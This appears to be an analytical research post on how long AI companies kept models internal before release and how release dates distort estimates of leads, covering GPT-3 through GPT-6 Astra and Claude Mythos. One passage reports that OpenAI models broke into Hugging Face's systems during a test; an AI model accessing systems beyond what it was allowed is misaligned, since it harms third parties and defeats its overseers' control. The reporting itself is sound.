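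The corrected figure does not show how long Anthropic would have needed without OpenAI's example. Opus finished training at least four and a half months after GPT-4's release, which gave Anthropic's researchers plenty of time to study what GPT-4 could do and adjust their plans.

If OpenAI had taken the longer delay its forecasters considered, GPT-4 would have come out in September 2023, and the release gap to Opus would have been six months instead of 12. The internal gap would have stayed the same if Anthropic had kept to its schedule, but Anthropic might have moved more slowly, because a later GPT-4 would have given rivals less reason to hurry.

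OpenAI's lead over the whole field ended when the first rival had a matching model, regardless of which company released one first. If Google's results for Ultra were right, that happened by December 2023, so OpenAI's lead over the field was at most about 16 months, even if its lead over Anthropic was as long as 19.

### What counts as a match

Whether Gemini Pro, the middle-sized model, had caught up with OpenAI's models depends on the test. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* reports MMLU scores of 65.2% for Gemini Pro, 67.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. By that measure Google had not yet caught up with OpenAI's previous generation. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024), an evaluation from the following month, also rates Gemini far below GPT-4 on text and code overall. But its evaluators preferred Gemini for translation, so a translator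 could reasonably have said that OpenAI's lead ended in December 2023. Gemini handled English idioms that GPT-4 translated literally, and its Chinese was often more elegant.

| Rival | Test of matching GPT-4 | Release gap | Internal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Translation, in an outside evaluation | About 9 months | At most 16 months |
| Gemini Ultra | Google's own results on many tasks | About 11 months | At most 16 months |
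| Claude 3 Opus | General ability | About 12 months | 12 to 19 months |

OpenAI also kept improving GPT-4 after August 2022. A reference page titled *GPT-4* lists new versions of the model in June and November 2023. By the time Opus came out, people were comparing it with versions that reflected a year or more of further work. A rival could have equalled the original model and still have seemed to be behind. Counting from the original's training date to the day a rival matched a later version overstates the lead, because the two dates are for different levels of capability.

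Scores from different testers cause a similar problem. OpenAI reported 86.4% on MMLU for the original GPT-4 base model, and the outside team measured 80.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Both gave the model five worked examples before each question. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models rather than the tests. Still, a rival that reported 83% would have been behind GPT-4 on one figure and ahead of it on the other, so the choice of figure could change the month in which GPT-4's lead appears to have ended.

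### GPT-3 and Gopher

The Google-owned lab DeepMind waited longer to publish its Gopher model than OpenAI waited to publish GPT-3, so the public record made OpenAI's lead look too long. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and DeepMind described Gopher, a larger model, 19 months later, in December 2021. Neither date is a release in the sense used for GPT-4, because OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-3 only after the paper and DeepMind decided not to make Gopher public.

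DeepMind had Gopher a year before it published the results. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) date the model to December 2020. Their estimate of carbon emissions from training lists a run of 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November and December 2020. DeepMind collected the web pages in the training data that same November, so the newest data was only about a month older than the finished model.

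Gopher had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks where their results could be compared. Someone following publications in the summer of 2021 would have seen no sign that DeepMind had passed GPT-3 the previous winter.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, uses the training date and finds that DeepMind had a better model seven months after GPT-3's publication. This is much shorter than 19 months, but it runs from OpenAI's paper to DeepMind's finished model, so it doesn't measure the internal gap. It is closer to a reaction time, though DeepMind wasn't only reacting to GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models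 before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

The internal gap needs a date for GPT-3's training, which OpenAI did not publish. Cottier's best guess, offered with low confidence, is October 2019, seven months before the paper. With the papers standing in for releases, the identity gives

19 + 7 − 12 = 14 months

The corrected lead is five months shorter than the 19 months between publication dates. The exact figure depends on Cottier's guess that OpenAI finished GPT-3 in October 2019, but it is fairly safe to say that the lead was shorter than 19 months. A lead of 19 months or more would require OpenAI to have finished GPT-3 by May 2019, five months earlier than Cottier thinks. OpenAI must have had GPT-3 by the time it published, so the lead cannot have been much less than seven months.

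Only part of this waiting was deliberate. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published four months sooner and DeepMind nine months sooner, which leaves about three months at each lab for testing the model and writing the paper. Because this work took equally long at both, the five-month error comes entirely from the difference in deliberate delay. A member of OpenAI's staff told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper partly out of concern about speeding up AI, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". Even a delay of months distorts a lead measured by publication dates, unless the follower waits just as long.

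Using only release dates would have made GPT-3's lead longer still. Gopher would not have appeared in the data, and the first comparable model on Cottier's list that outsiders could obtain was OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate GPT-3. Meta gave researchers access on request in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper by Cottier's count. GPT-3's lead was thus seven, 14, 19 or 23 months, depending on the events chosen, and quoting one of these numbers as the time rivals need to catch up is unclear unless those events are named.

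### The first Claude

Release dates may even give the wrong order for OpenAI's and Anthropic's first chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic released Claude three and a half months later, on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before Claude's release, states that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. If spring means March to May, Anthropic held Claude back for roughly nine to 12 months. Timelines by outsiders sometimes give August 2022 instead, which may refer to a later version. The company's own statement is better evidence, but it is not neutral, because ChatGPT was a great success by March 2023 and Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that it had not simply been slow.

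Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar account on a podcast three years later. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said the company feared a release would start an arms race, and he called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive". Amodei explained the motive but didn't give a month, and his account comes from the same company, so it only weakly confirms the date.

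If OpenAI finished its first comparable chatbot only shortly before launching ChatGPT, Anthropic was six to nine months ahead. If OpenAI also had one by early 2022, the two were about level or OpenAI was first. Settling the order would require a date from inside OpenAI and a way to compare the early versions. The Claude of spring 2022 was probably worse than the one Anthropic released a year later, just as the August GPT-4 was rougher than the March one. ChatGPT's earlier release is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI was ahead.

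Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude* (2023) that it had spent "the past few months" before the release testing the model with partners including Notion and Quora. Employees of other companies therefore knew roughly how good Claude was by early 2023, perhaps somewhat sooner.

Anthropic also said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between the model and the public state of the art had become smaller, so its rivals' releases helped determine when it stopped holding the model back. A company with this policy releases a model at about the time the public state of the art catches up, so its release gap stays small however far ahead it was. This is a more serious problem than a fixed delay, because the length of the delay depends on the size of the lead.

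### How large the errors were, and in which direction

| Pair | Gap in the public record | Internal gap | Error in the public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 12 months between releases | 12 to 19 months | Up to 7 months too short |
| GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra | 11 months between releases | At most 16 months | At most 5 months too short, possibly too long |
| GPT-3 and Gopher | 19 months between papers | About 14 months | About 5 months too long |
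| ChatGPT and the first Claude | 3.5 months between releases, OpenAI first | Unknown; Anthropic may have been 6 to 9 months ahead | Possibly the wrong order |

These errors are large compared with the leads. Opus's lag behind GPT-4 may have been more than 1.5 times as long as the release dates suggest, while the publication dates for GPT-3 and Gopher overstate GPT-3's lead by about a third.

If Cottier's guess about GPT-3 is right, OpenAI held both GPT-3 and GPT-4 for about seven months. The error from measuring leads by public dates changes sign because the followers held their models for such different lengths of time. DeepMind kept Gopher for a year before announcing it, while Anthropic held Claude 3 Opus for at most about seven months.

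The companies' reasons for waiting may explain some of the difference. DeepMind built Gopher for its own researchers and had no launch to hurry for. By March 2024 Anthropic was selling Claude to customers who could switch to GPT-4, so it lost sales every month it waited. Followers with products to sell probably hold their models for less time than research labs do, which would make release gaps from the later years more likely to understate the leader's actual lead. This is a guess based on one example of each kind.

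These pairs are also not a random sample, since outsiders know about them only because the developers chose to publish training dates or talk about old decisions. For a pair of models from these years with no known internal dates, it seems best to leave the release gap unadjusted and allow an error of at least half a year in either direction. Adding GPT-4's seven-month delay to every gap would have made the estimate for Gopher worse.

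## OpenAI's reasoning work before o1 and how soon rivals matched it

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, but it has never published when the method behind it first worked. Interviews, press reports and a talk by one of the researchers together place that result between late July and the end of December 2023. OpenAI therefore had the technique for roughly eight to 14 months before outsiders could use a model built with it.

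### What the technique is

Before o1, a chatbot began its answer as soon as it had received the question. Researchers already knew that a model did better when asked to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. OpenAI's advance was to use reinforcement learning to make the model good at this reasoning. In the version rivals later published, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, lets it write a long chain of thought, and rewards it when the final answer is right. After many rounds, the kinds of reasoning that lead to right answers become more common.

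OpenAI has kept its own training method secret. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview from soon after the release, Akkaya would say only that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to think. Brown said the team had long discussed how to get a model to notice its mistakes and try another approach. The model began to do both once they let it think for longer. It also kept getting better with more thinking time, so OpenAI could improve its models without making them bigger.

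### From MathGen to o1-preview

TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* reports that Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on MathGen, a team teaching language models to solve high-school competition problems. That date shows when the effort was under way, but not when it succeeded. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the work took years and that a lot of it didn't succeed, so a lead counted from 2022 would include time spent on failed attempts.

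In May 2023 OpenAI published a paper on process supervision. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, mentions it as earlier work in the same direction as o1. People marked each step of GPT-4's solutions as good or bad, about a million marks in all, and OpenAI used the marks to train a second model as a grader. GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each problem in a sample of competition problems, and the solution the grader picked was correct 78% of the time. A grader trained only on final answers reached 72.4%, and taking GPT-4's most common answer gave 69.6%.

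The paper is firm evidence of what OpenAI could do by May 2023, but its technique differs from o1's. The grader chose among GPT-4's solutions without making GPT-4 better at reasoning. Lightman (2023), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk posted on 21 July 2023, called training a model to write better solutions in the first place an open question. When an audience member asked about training on machine-made data, he said the important problem was how to improve a big model using that same model, and that he didn't think anyone had conclusive findings on it.

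That reply is the best evidence for an earliest possible discovery date, because Lightman gave it before there was any discovery to take credit for. He could have been protecting a secret or unaware of a colleague's result. But he later told Sequoia Capital that he had been less sure of the approach than Brown until he saw it work, which suggests he had seen nothing convincing by July 2023.

Lightman changed his mind after seeing a model trained with the new method score higher on mathematics tests than any of OpenAI's purpose-built systems. When the model got stuck, it would write that it had gone wrong, step back and look for another path, which he had not expected a language model to do. Brown thought that he too had become convinced at about the same time. Neither of them gave a date for this first convincing result.

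TechCrunch reported in 2025 that the breakthrough came in 2023 and that OpenAI called it first Q* and then Strawberry. Two sources told the outlet that OpenAI set up a team under the researcher Daniel Selsam shortly afterward, and that the team's work later became part of the o1 project. Lightman recalled that the company decided to pursue the idea once researchers showed it the evidence. The year is probably right, since several people had a chance to correct it. It is less certain that the name Q* referred to one particular result, because people looking back tend to connect events that were separate at the time.

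Press reports from the period give exact dates but few details of what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* recounts that on 16 November 2023, the day before OpenAI's board dismissed him, chief executive Sam Altman told an audience he had been present for an advance at the frontier in the "last couple of weeks". He didn't say what it was. Six days later, Reuters reported on Q*, which could do grade-school mathematics and which some staff regarded as a breakthrough.

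There is better evidence of a capable model in 2024. In July of that year Reuters reported, in a story carried by TechCentral, that Strawberry was the new name for Q*. Two people told Reuters that earlier in the year they had watched what OpenAI staff called Q* demonstrations, in which the system answered hard science and mathematics questions that no commercial model could solve. In May Reuters had seen an internal document that described a plan to use Strawberry models for web research. On 9 July OpenAI showed its staff a project that it said had human-like reasoning, though Reuters could not confirm that this was Strawberry.

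### Whether Q* in November 2023 was already o1

Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from the first report of Q* in November 2023 to the release of o1-preview. Their footnote supports only the weaker claim that something called Q* existed by November 2023, and a project can have a codename before it has any results.

Grade-school mathematics alone cannot have been the breakthrough, because by November 2023 the public had been using GPT-4, which could already do it, for eight months. In July 2023 Lightman said that GPT-4 solved about 92% of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school problems. He thought the best possible score was about 94%, because some of the official answers were wrong. OpenAI considered the test more or less solved and had moved on to competition problems.

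The description could still fit a real discovery if a much smaller model had reached GPT-4's level through the new kind of training, because researchers would then have been impressed by the method. Reuters' sources may also not have been close to the work and described it badly.

The result that convinced Lightman was well beyond grade-school level. It beat OpenAI's purpose-built systems, which presumably included the one that solved 78% of competition problems. Either Reuters' sources understated this result, or they had heard about an earlier one. If they had heard about an earlier one, and TechCrunch has the right year, the result that convinced Lightman came in the last weeks of 2023.

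Ten months is therefore a reasonable estimate for the technique but too long for a model as good as o1-preview. The earliest evidence of a system that could do what commercial models could not comes from the Q* demonstrations of 2024, two to eight months before o1-preview's release.

| Candidate discovery date | What OpenAI had by then | Time until o1-preview | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
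| 2022 | A team working on mathematics | 20 to 32 months | Good for the team, but there was no result yet |
| May 2023 | A grader that picks GPT-4's best solution | About 15 months | Firm date, different technique |
| Late July to December 2023 | The result that staff later called the breakthrough | 8 to 14 months | Fair; the start comes from Lightman's talk and the end from later reporting |
| Early November 2023 | The advance Altman mentioned | About 10 months | Firm date, but the subject is a guess |
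| 22 November 2023 | Something called Q* | Just under 10 months | Firm for the name, poor for what it could do |
| January to early July 2024 | A system that beat commercial models on hard questions | 2 to 8 months | Fair; two unnamed witnesses |
| 3 September 2024 | A version of o1-preview that METR could test | 9 days | Firm, but only a minimum |

The third row gives the best range for the technique and the sixth the best for a trained model.

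OpenAI spent much of the time before o1's release on development, whereas GPT-4 was already trained seven months before its release. Brown compared the task with the GPT series, where bigger models took years to build even though it was clear early on that they would be better. Lightman said that many of OpenAI's problems are engineering problems, such as running new algorithms on new machines at a scale nobody has tried. OpenAI also had to take scarce staff and chips from other work, according to TechCrunch. A rival that made the same discovery would have needed development time too.

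### The rivals' reasoning models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview. Google released an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and a paper explaining its training, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 with its own paper. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out on 24 February.

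Less is known about when these companies began. DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1, in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, so it had part of the method seven months before o1-preview. It built R1 on a base model released on 26 December 2024, but R1-Lite-Preview shows that its reasoning training worked before then. Anthropic gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training-data cutoff as November 2024, so it had the finished model for at most 115 days before release. Anthropic's first convincing result could be much older. Google's release and Moonshot's announcement give only the latest possible date for theirs.

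OpenAI held its result for eight to 14 months before releasing o1-preview in September 2024, so the internal gap depends mostly on whether a rival had a convincing result before that release. A rival that did not was at least eight months behind, and at most 14 months plus the time between the two companies' releases. A rival that did could have been anywhere from level with OpenAI to 14 months behind.

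| Rival model | Release gap after o1-preview | Internal gap if the rival's first result came after o1-preview | Internal gap if it came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 2.3 months | 8 to 16 months | 0 to 14 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3.2 months | 8 to 17 months | 0 to 14 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 months | As for R1-Lite-Preview | As for R1-Lite-Preview |
| Kimi k1.5 | 4.3 months, to the announcement | 8 to 18 months | 0 to 14 months |
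| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.4 months | 8 to 19 months | 0 to 14 months |

R1 has no range of its own because the gaps are for the technique, which DeepSeek already had by November. People usually compare R1, which was a better model than R1-Lite-Preview, with the full version of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. By that comparison, DeepSeek's release gap was 46 days.

OpenAI's lead was probably shorter for a trained model than for the technique. DeepSeek reported that R1-Lite-Preview did about as well as o1-preview on competition mathematics. If the system in the Q* demonstrations was no better than R1-Lite-Preview, and OpenAI did not have it before January 2024, OpenAI was at most about 11 months ahead of DeepSeek.

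### Hidden lead, public ingredients or fast reaction

The release gaps suggest a lead of a few months. Anyone who believes that secrecy hid a lead of about a year has to show that rivals had nothing convincing before September 2024. There is reason to doubt that, because most of the ingredients were public. Lightman covered several in a July 2023 talk, including chain-of-thought prompting, OpenAI's 2021 work on grading solutions, and Google's Minerva, a model trained on extra mathematical text that reached 50.3% on the competition problems. OpenAI also released 800,000 of its step-by-step marks so that others could build graders.

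One of Reuters' sources said that Strawberry resembled Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 Stanford method in which a model repeatedly creates its own training data. TechCentral's copy of the Reuters story also reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft were trying out ways to improve reasoning. TechCrunch says the individual techniques behind Strawberry were not new and credits OpenAI with combining them.

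But even OpenAI, which had the same ingredients and a team assigned to the problem, needed until 2023 to get a result. In July 2024 researchers were still arguing about whether language models could plan, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, frequently said that they could not reason as people do. Former OpenAI employees told TechCrunch that competing labs could not always invest so heavily in an idea. This makes it likely that rivals were running small experiments in mid-2024, but less likely that any of them had seen what Lightman saw.

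DeepSeek released a rival to o1-preview ten weeks after it came out, whereas OpenAI had needed eight to 14 months to get from a first result to a release. In those ten weeks, a company with no earlier work would have had to collect problems, get reinforcement learning to run stably on a large model, and train and test it. More plausibly, DeepSeek already had the tools from its work on mathematics and decided to use them far more heavily after seeing o1-preview.

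OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons, and Brown compared this to keeping a model's weights private. But the company published charts showing that the model improved with more thinking time. Brown told Sequoia Capital that he had wondered whether people would see how much that mattered and was surprised by how many did. Rivals couldn't copy o1's reasoning directly from the product, but they knew that the approach worked and that using more compute would improve results.

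The ten weeks may also understate how long DeepSeek had to react. Reuters had described Strawberry in July, and by then OpenAI had been privately telling developers and other outsiders that it was close to releasing technology with much better reasoning. A company that took the July story seriously had 131 days before R1-Lite-Preview, not 69. Such hints make it hard to tell how much of a rival's work was independent discovery and how much was a reaction to OpenAI.

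OpenAI could have had a hidden lead of about a year even though DeepSeek reacted to o1 within ten weeks. If OpenAI had its result in November 2023 and DeepSeek got one between September and November 2024, the internal gap was about 10 to 12 months. This seems the best account of DeepSeek's case, though it depends on the guess that DeepSeek's earlier work had produced nothing as convincing. A dated memo from inside DeepSeek or Google reporting such a result in the first half of 2024 would overturn this account and reduce the internal gap to under eight months.

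### What OpenAI thought its rivals knew

Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI, though secretive about its reasoning work, wrongly assumed that other companies already knew about it. They don't name a source or say which companies. If the claim is true, OpenAI underestimated its own lead, which counts against the idea that everyone was close.

OpenAI's conduct only partly fits the claim. Reuters' source said that how Strawberry worked was a closely kept secret even inside the company. The o1 team also worried about a leak when people online began asking chatbots how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", though as far as the team knew, this was a coincidence. OpenAI would have had less to protect if it thought its rivals had the same method, but it might still have guarded its timing and the details that made the method work. The claim is hearsay and doesn't specify how long rivals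 remained unaware, so it can't narrow the ranges in the table.

Buck and Anders think secrets of this size have become rarer. Their median guess is that working inside a leading AI company is now worth about as much as seeing public information and industry gossip 2.5 months early, and the staff they asked gave a similar figure. This estimates how useful the information is for making AI go well, not how far ahead any company is. It suggests they see the reasoning work as an exception.

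### The bends in OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves

Anthropic's lag looks longer if it is measured by when its models began to improve faster, rather than by when its first reasoning model appeared. nostalgebraist made this argument in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes. It dates the 2024 acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index to the middle or later part of that year. Scores separated by company show that the acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which overtook the others and for a while set the pace for the whole field. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025.

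Most people attribute the 2024 acceleration to reasoning training. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause, when it could be the same technique reaching large scale about a year later. The dates imply a gap of about 10 to 17 months, two to three times the gap between the releases of o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

That gap would have to be between the times when each company began using enough reasoning training to change its rate of progress. It cannot be between discovery dates, because Anthropic was selling a reasoning model by February 2025. A company could plausibly have the method early and commit to it late, since OpenAI's work took months to scale up. If both companies took about as long to release models after scaling up the method, the gap between the bends is also a fair estimate of the gap between their decisions to scale up.

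The main competing explanation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It also found that most of the increase probably comes from AI systems doing AI research. If that is right, the 2025 bend does not indicate when Anthropic caught up on reasoning.

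nostalgebraist's objection is that the field as a whole has not doubled its speed twice, which would have left it moving four times as fast as before 2024. Each company doubled its speed once. Nobody explained OpenAI's acceleration by the help its staff got from AI agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the evidence differently, though not in reply to nostalgebraist. Cotra accepts METR's account and concludes that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires that progress has doubled and that the automation of research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause. nostalgebraist's explanation is compatible with the doubling but attributes it to another cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did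 not see the unredacted report, so the post adds an interpretation but no new inside evidence.

A third explanation is model size. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic moved from its Opus models to the larger Mythos family, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay accepts METR's case against a jump alone but finds that a jump with a milder acceleration fits quite well. Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview in February 2026, so on this fit much of the change came after the date nostalgebraist gives. A bigger model could then explain part of what looks like the late arrival of reasoning training.

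In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) discusses a later METR analysis and writes that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years before a model called Spud in roughly March 2026. That would strengthen half of nostalgebraist's argument, because reasoning training is a more convincing cause of OpenAI's 2024 acceleration if pre-training was contributing little. But it weakens the comparison with Anthropic, whose steady progress over the same period may have combined gains from pre-training with early gains from reasoning that nobody can now separate. The METR analysis also concerns a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pre-training results, so OpenAI may have sped up a second time on a measure other than the index.

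The scores are too noisy to date the bend in one company's scores closely. Even for the whole field, Epoch AI reports that the change appears six months later on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete than on the index. Recent scores in Epoch AI's model table are uncertain by about three points either way, which is two and a half months of progress at the current rate. Claude Fable 5 took the top score from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 by less than one point, and their margins of error overlap almost completely. OpenAI made four of the five previous record-setting reasoning models, going back to November 2025, and Google made the other. Anthropic has caught up, as nostalgebraist says, but it took the lead only recently and by a small margin.

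Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be weaker on tasks where correctness is hard to check, because these are harder to train on with reinforcement learning. A bend on the index mostly shows when a company's training began to improve results on problems with clear answers. If Anthropic first aimed its reasoning training at work that the benchmarks measure poorly, its bend would come later than its real progress.

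nostalgebraist's argument gives some reason to think that Anthropic trailed in using the technique at scale by more than its five-month release gap. It is much weaker evidence about when Anthropic discovered the technique. A record of how much computing power Anthropic spent on reinforcement learning in each quarter of 2025 would help decide between the late arrival of reasoning training and faster research by AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, giving as its reason that the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

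## How long models stayed internal in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for about seven months and its reasoning technique for at least eight, but it had fewer serious rivals then. A company that waits now can lose customers. In early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares. OpenAI was warning that the safeguards on a new model, Astra, might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic released updates meant to address complaints about the cost of its latest models and their refusal of harmless requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

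Training-data cutoffs are some evidence that holding times have fallen. They imply that Anthropic held Claude Opus 4.6 for at most 188 days and Claude Fable 5 for at most 159 days, whereas OpenAI held GPT-4 for at least 195 days. The real difference is probably larger, because Anthropic still had to train its models after gathering the data. But the figures are not quite comparable, because GPT-4's starts before months of refinement, while a cutoff limits only the age of the final model.

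A January 2025 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests a longer delay. He said the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, about seven and three months before he spoke. It therefore held the model for two to five months before release if he meant the June version, or six to nine months if he meant the October one.

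If the October version was the same model with further training, as the shared name suggests, the June figures are the better guide because the public already had most of the underlying ability by June. Amodei also left it unclear whether he was dating only pre-training or all of the training. If he meant only pre-training, his figures are comparable with GPT-4's seven months, and two to five months would be a clear reduction. If he meant all of the training, a finished model was held back for two to five months, whereas OpenAI held the finished GPT-4 assistant for at most about three and a half months.

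### What a head start of 2.5 months measures

Buck and Anders estimate that a job at a leading AI company is worth 2.5 months of foresight, which is not the same as how long a company keeps a model internal before releasing it. Buck, who drafted the post, compares the job to a crystal ball that shows what Buck would otherwise learn later.

The crystal ball would show news from every company, while an employee mostly sees news from their own. Someone at a company that held every model for six months would know about those models six months early but would still have to wait for news of its rivals. That person might reasonably value the job at much less than six months of foresight, so an estimate of 2.5 months doesn't rule out longer holding times.

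Some of what employees know may never become public, which would push the estimate the other way. Buck and Anders put the most weight on knowledge of how companies train models to behave well, and they also value knowing which people inside a company can be trusted. They rank knowledge of new models' capabilities second and knowledge of algorithms last. Even if a company released every model on the day it finished training, its staff would still have a valuable information advantage.

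The estimate also depends on who makes it. Buck regularly talks to company researchers and hears industry rumours, so a less well-connected person would learn more from the same job. For all these reasons, the 2.5 months cannot be used as a holding time in the identity that links release gaps to internal gaps.

Buck and Anders treat Claude Mythos Preview as a partial exception to the quick releases they see today because, by their account, Anthropic published test results about a month after its staff began using the model. The interval was actually six weeks. The results showed the public what the model could do, but outsiders still could not use it.

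### Mythos Preview and its public successor

Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 12 days after the leak and 42 days after its staff began using an early version on 24 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that signs of strong general ability had appeared during training. Some staff therefore knew before 24 February that the model was unusual, so counting from that day gives a minimum holding time.

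The card was Anthropic's first for a model it did not put on general sale. Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and added that its formal safety policy did not require the restriction. The leak probably didn't cause the restriction either, because the leaked draft of the announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), already described a plan to give early access to organisations that defend against hackers. In the same draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead" of any other in hacking ability. If that was right, Anthropic was in the position where a company loses least by waiting.

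On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 105 days after staff first used Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Their general ability was at least close to that of Mythos Preview, so the public waited about three and a half months or slightly longer for the general ability that Anthropic's staff had in February. The release did not give the public the same access to hacking ability, because the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead when Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity.

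Three days after the release, Anthropic suspended access to both models to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Willison (2026) quotes these dates from the standing instructions that Anthropic gives a later model, Claude Opus 5. The release date is still 9 June, because outsiders could use the model then and rivals had three days to study it. But an analyst comparing the best models available on each day would have to leave out Fable 5 for 19 days. Any lead that a rival appeared to gain in that time would have resulted from the export controls rather than from research.

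A capability can also reach the public in stages. Axios reported that September's updated models would intervene in 85% fewer medical and biology questions. Fable 5 was released in June, but some users probably had to wait until September for help that its safeguards had blocked.

### Two models that OpenAI and Anthropic did not plan to release

By mid-July 2026 both companies had internal models they did not intend to sell. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed its model, Model 2, on 14 August and described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident about the model's risks than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. This also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how large a lead Model 2 represented.

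OpenAI's unreleased model became known through an accident in July, when several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable model without a public name. OpenAI later described the unnamed model as a research prototype it had never meant to release, as Gizmodo reported, and said it had deactivated the model and restricted access to it.

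OpenAI published its account of the break-in on 21 July, and according to Fortune (2026), the company did not notice the break-in until a week after it happened, so the prototype existed by 14 July at the latest. The prototype will presumably never be released, but its capabilities may have reached the public through Astra, which, like the prototype, was stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra matched the prototype, the public waited at least seven weeks for those capabilities. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the two.

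### Astra

About a month before releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed what the model could do. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) wrote on 1 August that OpenAI had used an internal version to solve ten problems whose main results nobody had made progress on for at least a decade. OpenAI had also translated the results into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. That took time, so the model must have existed before August.

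On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

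OpenAI released the model two days later. According to its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations would get access that day and paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The holding time was thus at least 33 days. It was longer for the most advanced hacking abilities, which OpenAI at first reserved for a small group of testers.

OpenAI said it had delayed both Astra's development and its release, and the two kinds of delay affect measured leads differently. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI did not restart a large run until 28 August. These pauses postponed models that did not exist yet, so they pushed back those models' discovery dates and changed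 the internal gap between OpenAI and its rivals. The extra weeks spent testing safeguards postponed the release of a model OpenAI already had, so they lengthened the holding time and changed only the release gap.

Astra's release date reflects both kinds of delay. OpenAI has not published its original planned date, so outsiders cannot tell how many weeks the company added or how many of them came before the model was ready.

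| Model or capability | Earliest documented internal date | Release | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if Amodei meant the June version | January to April 2024 | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| Mythos Preview's general ability | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, through Fable 5 | At least 105 days |
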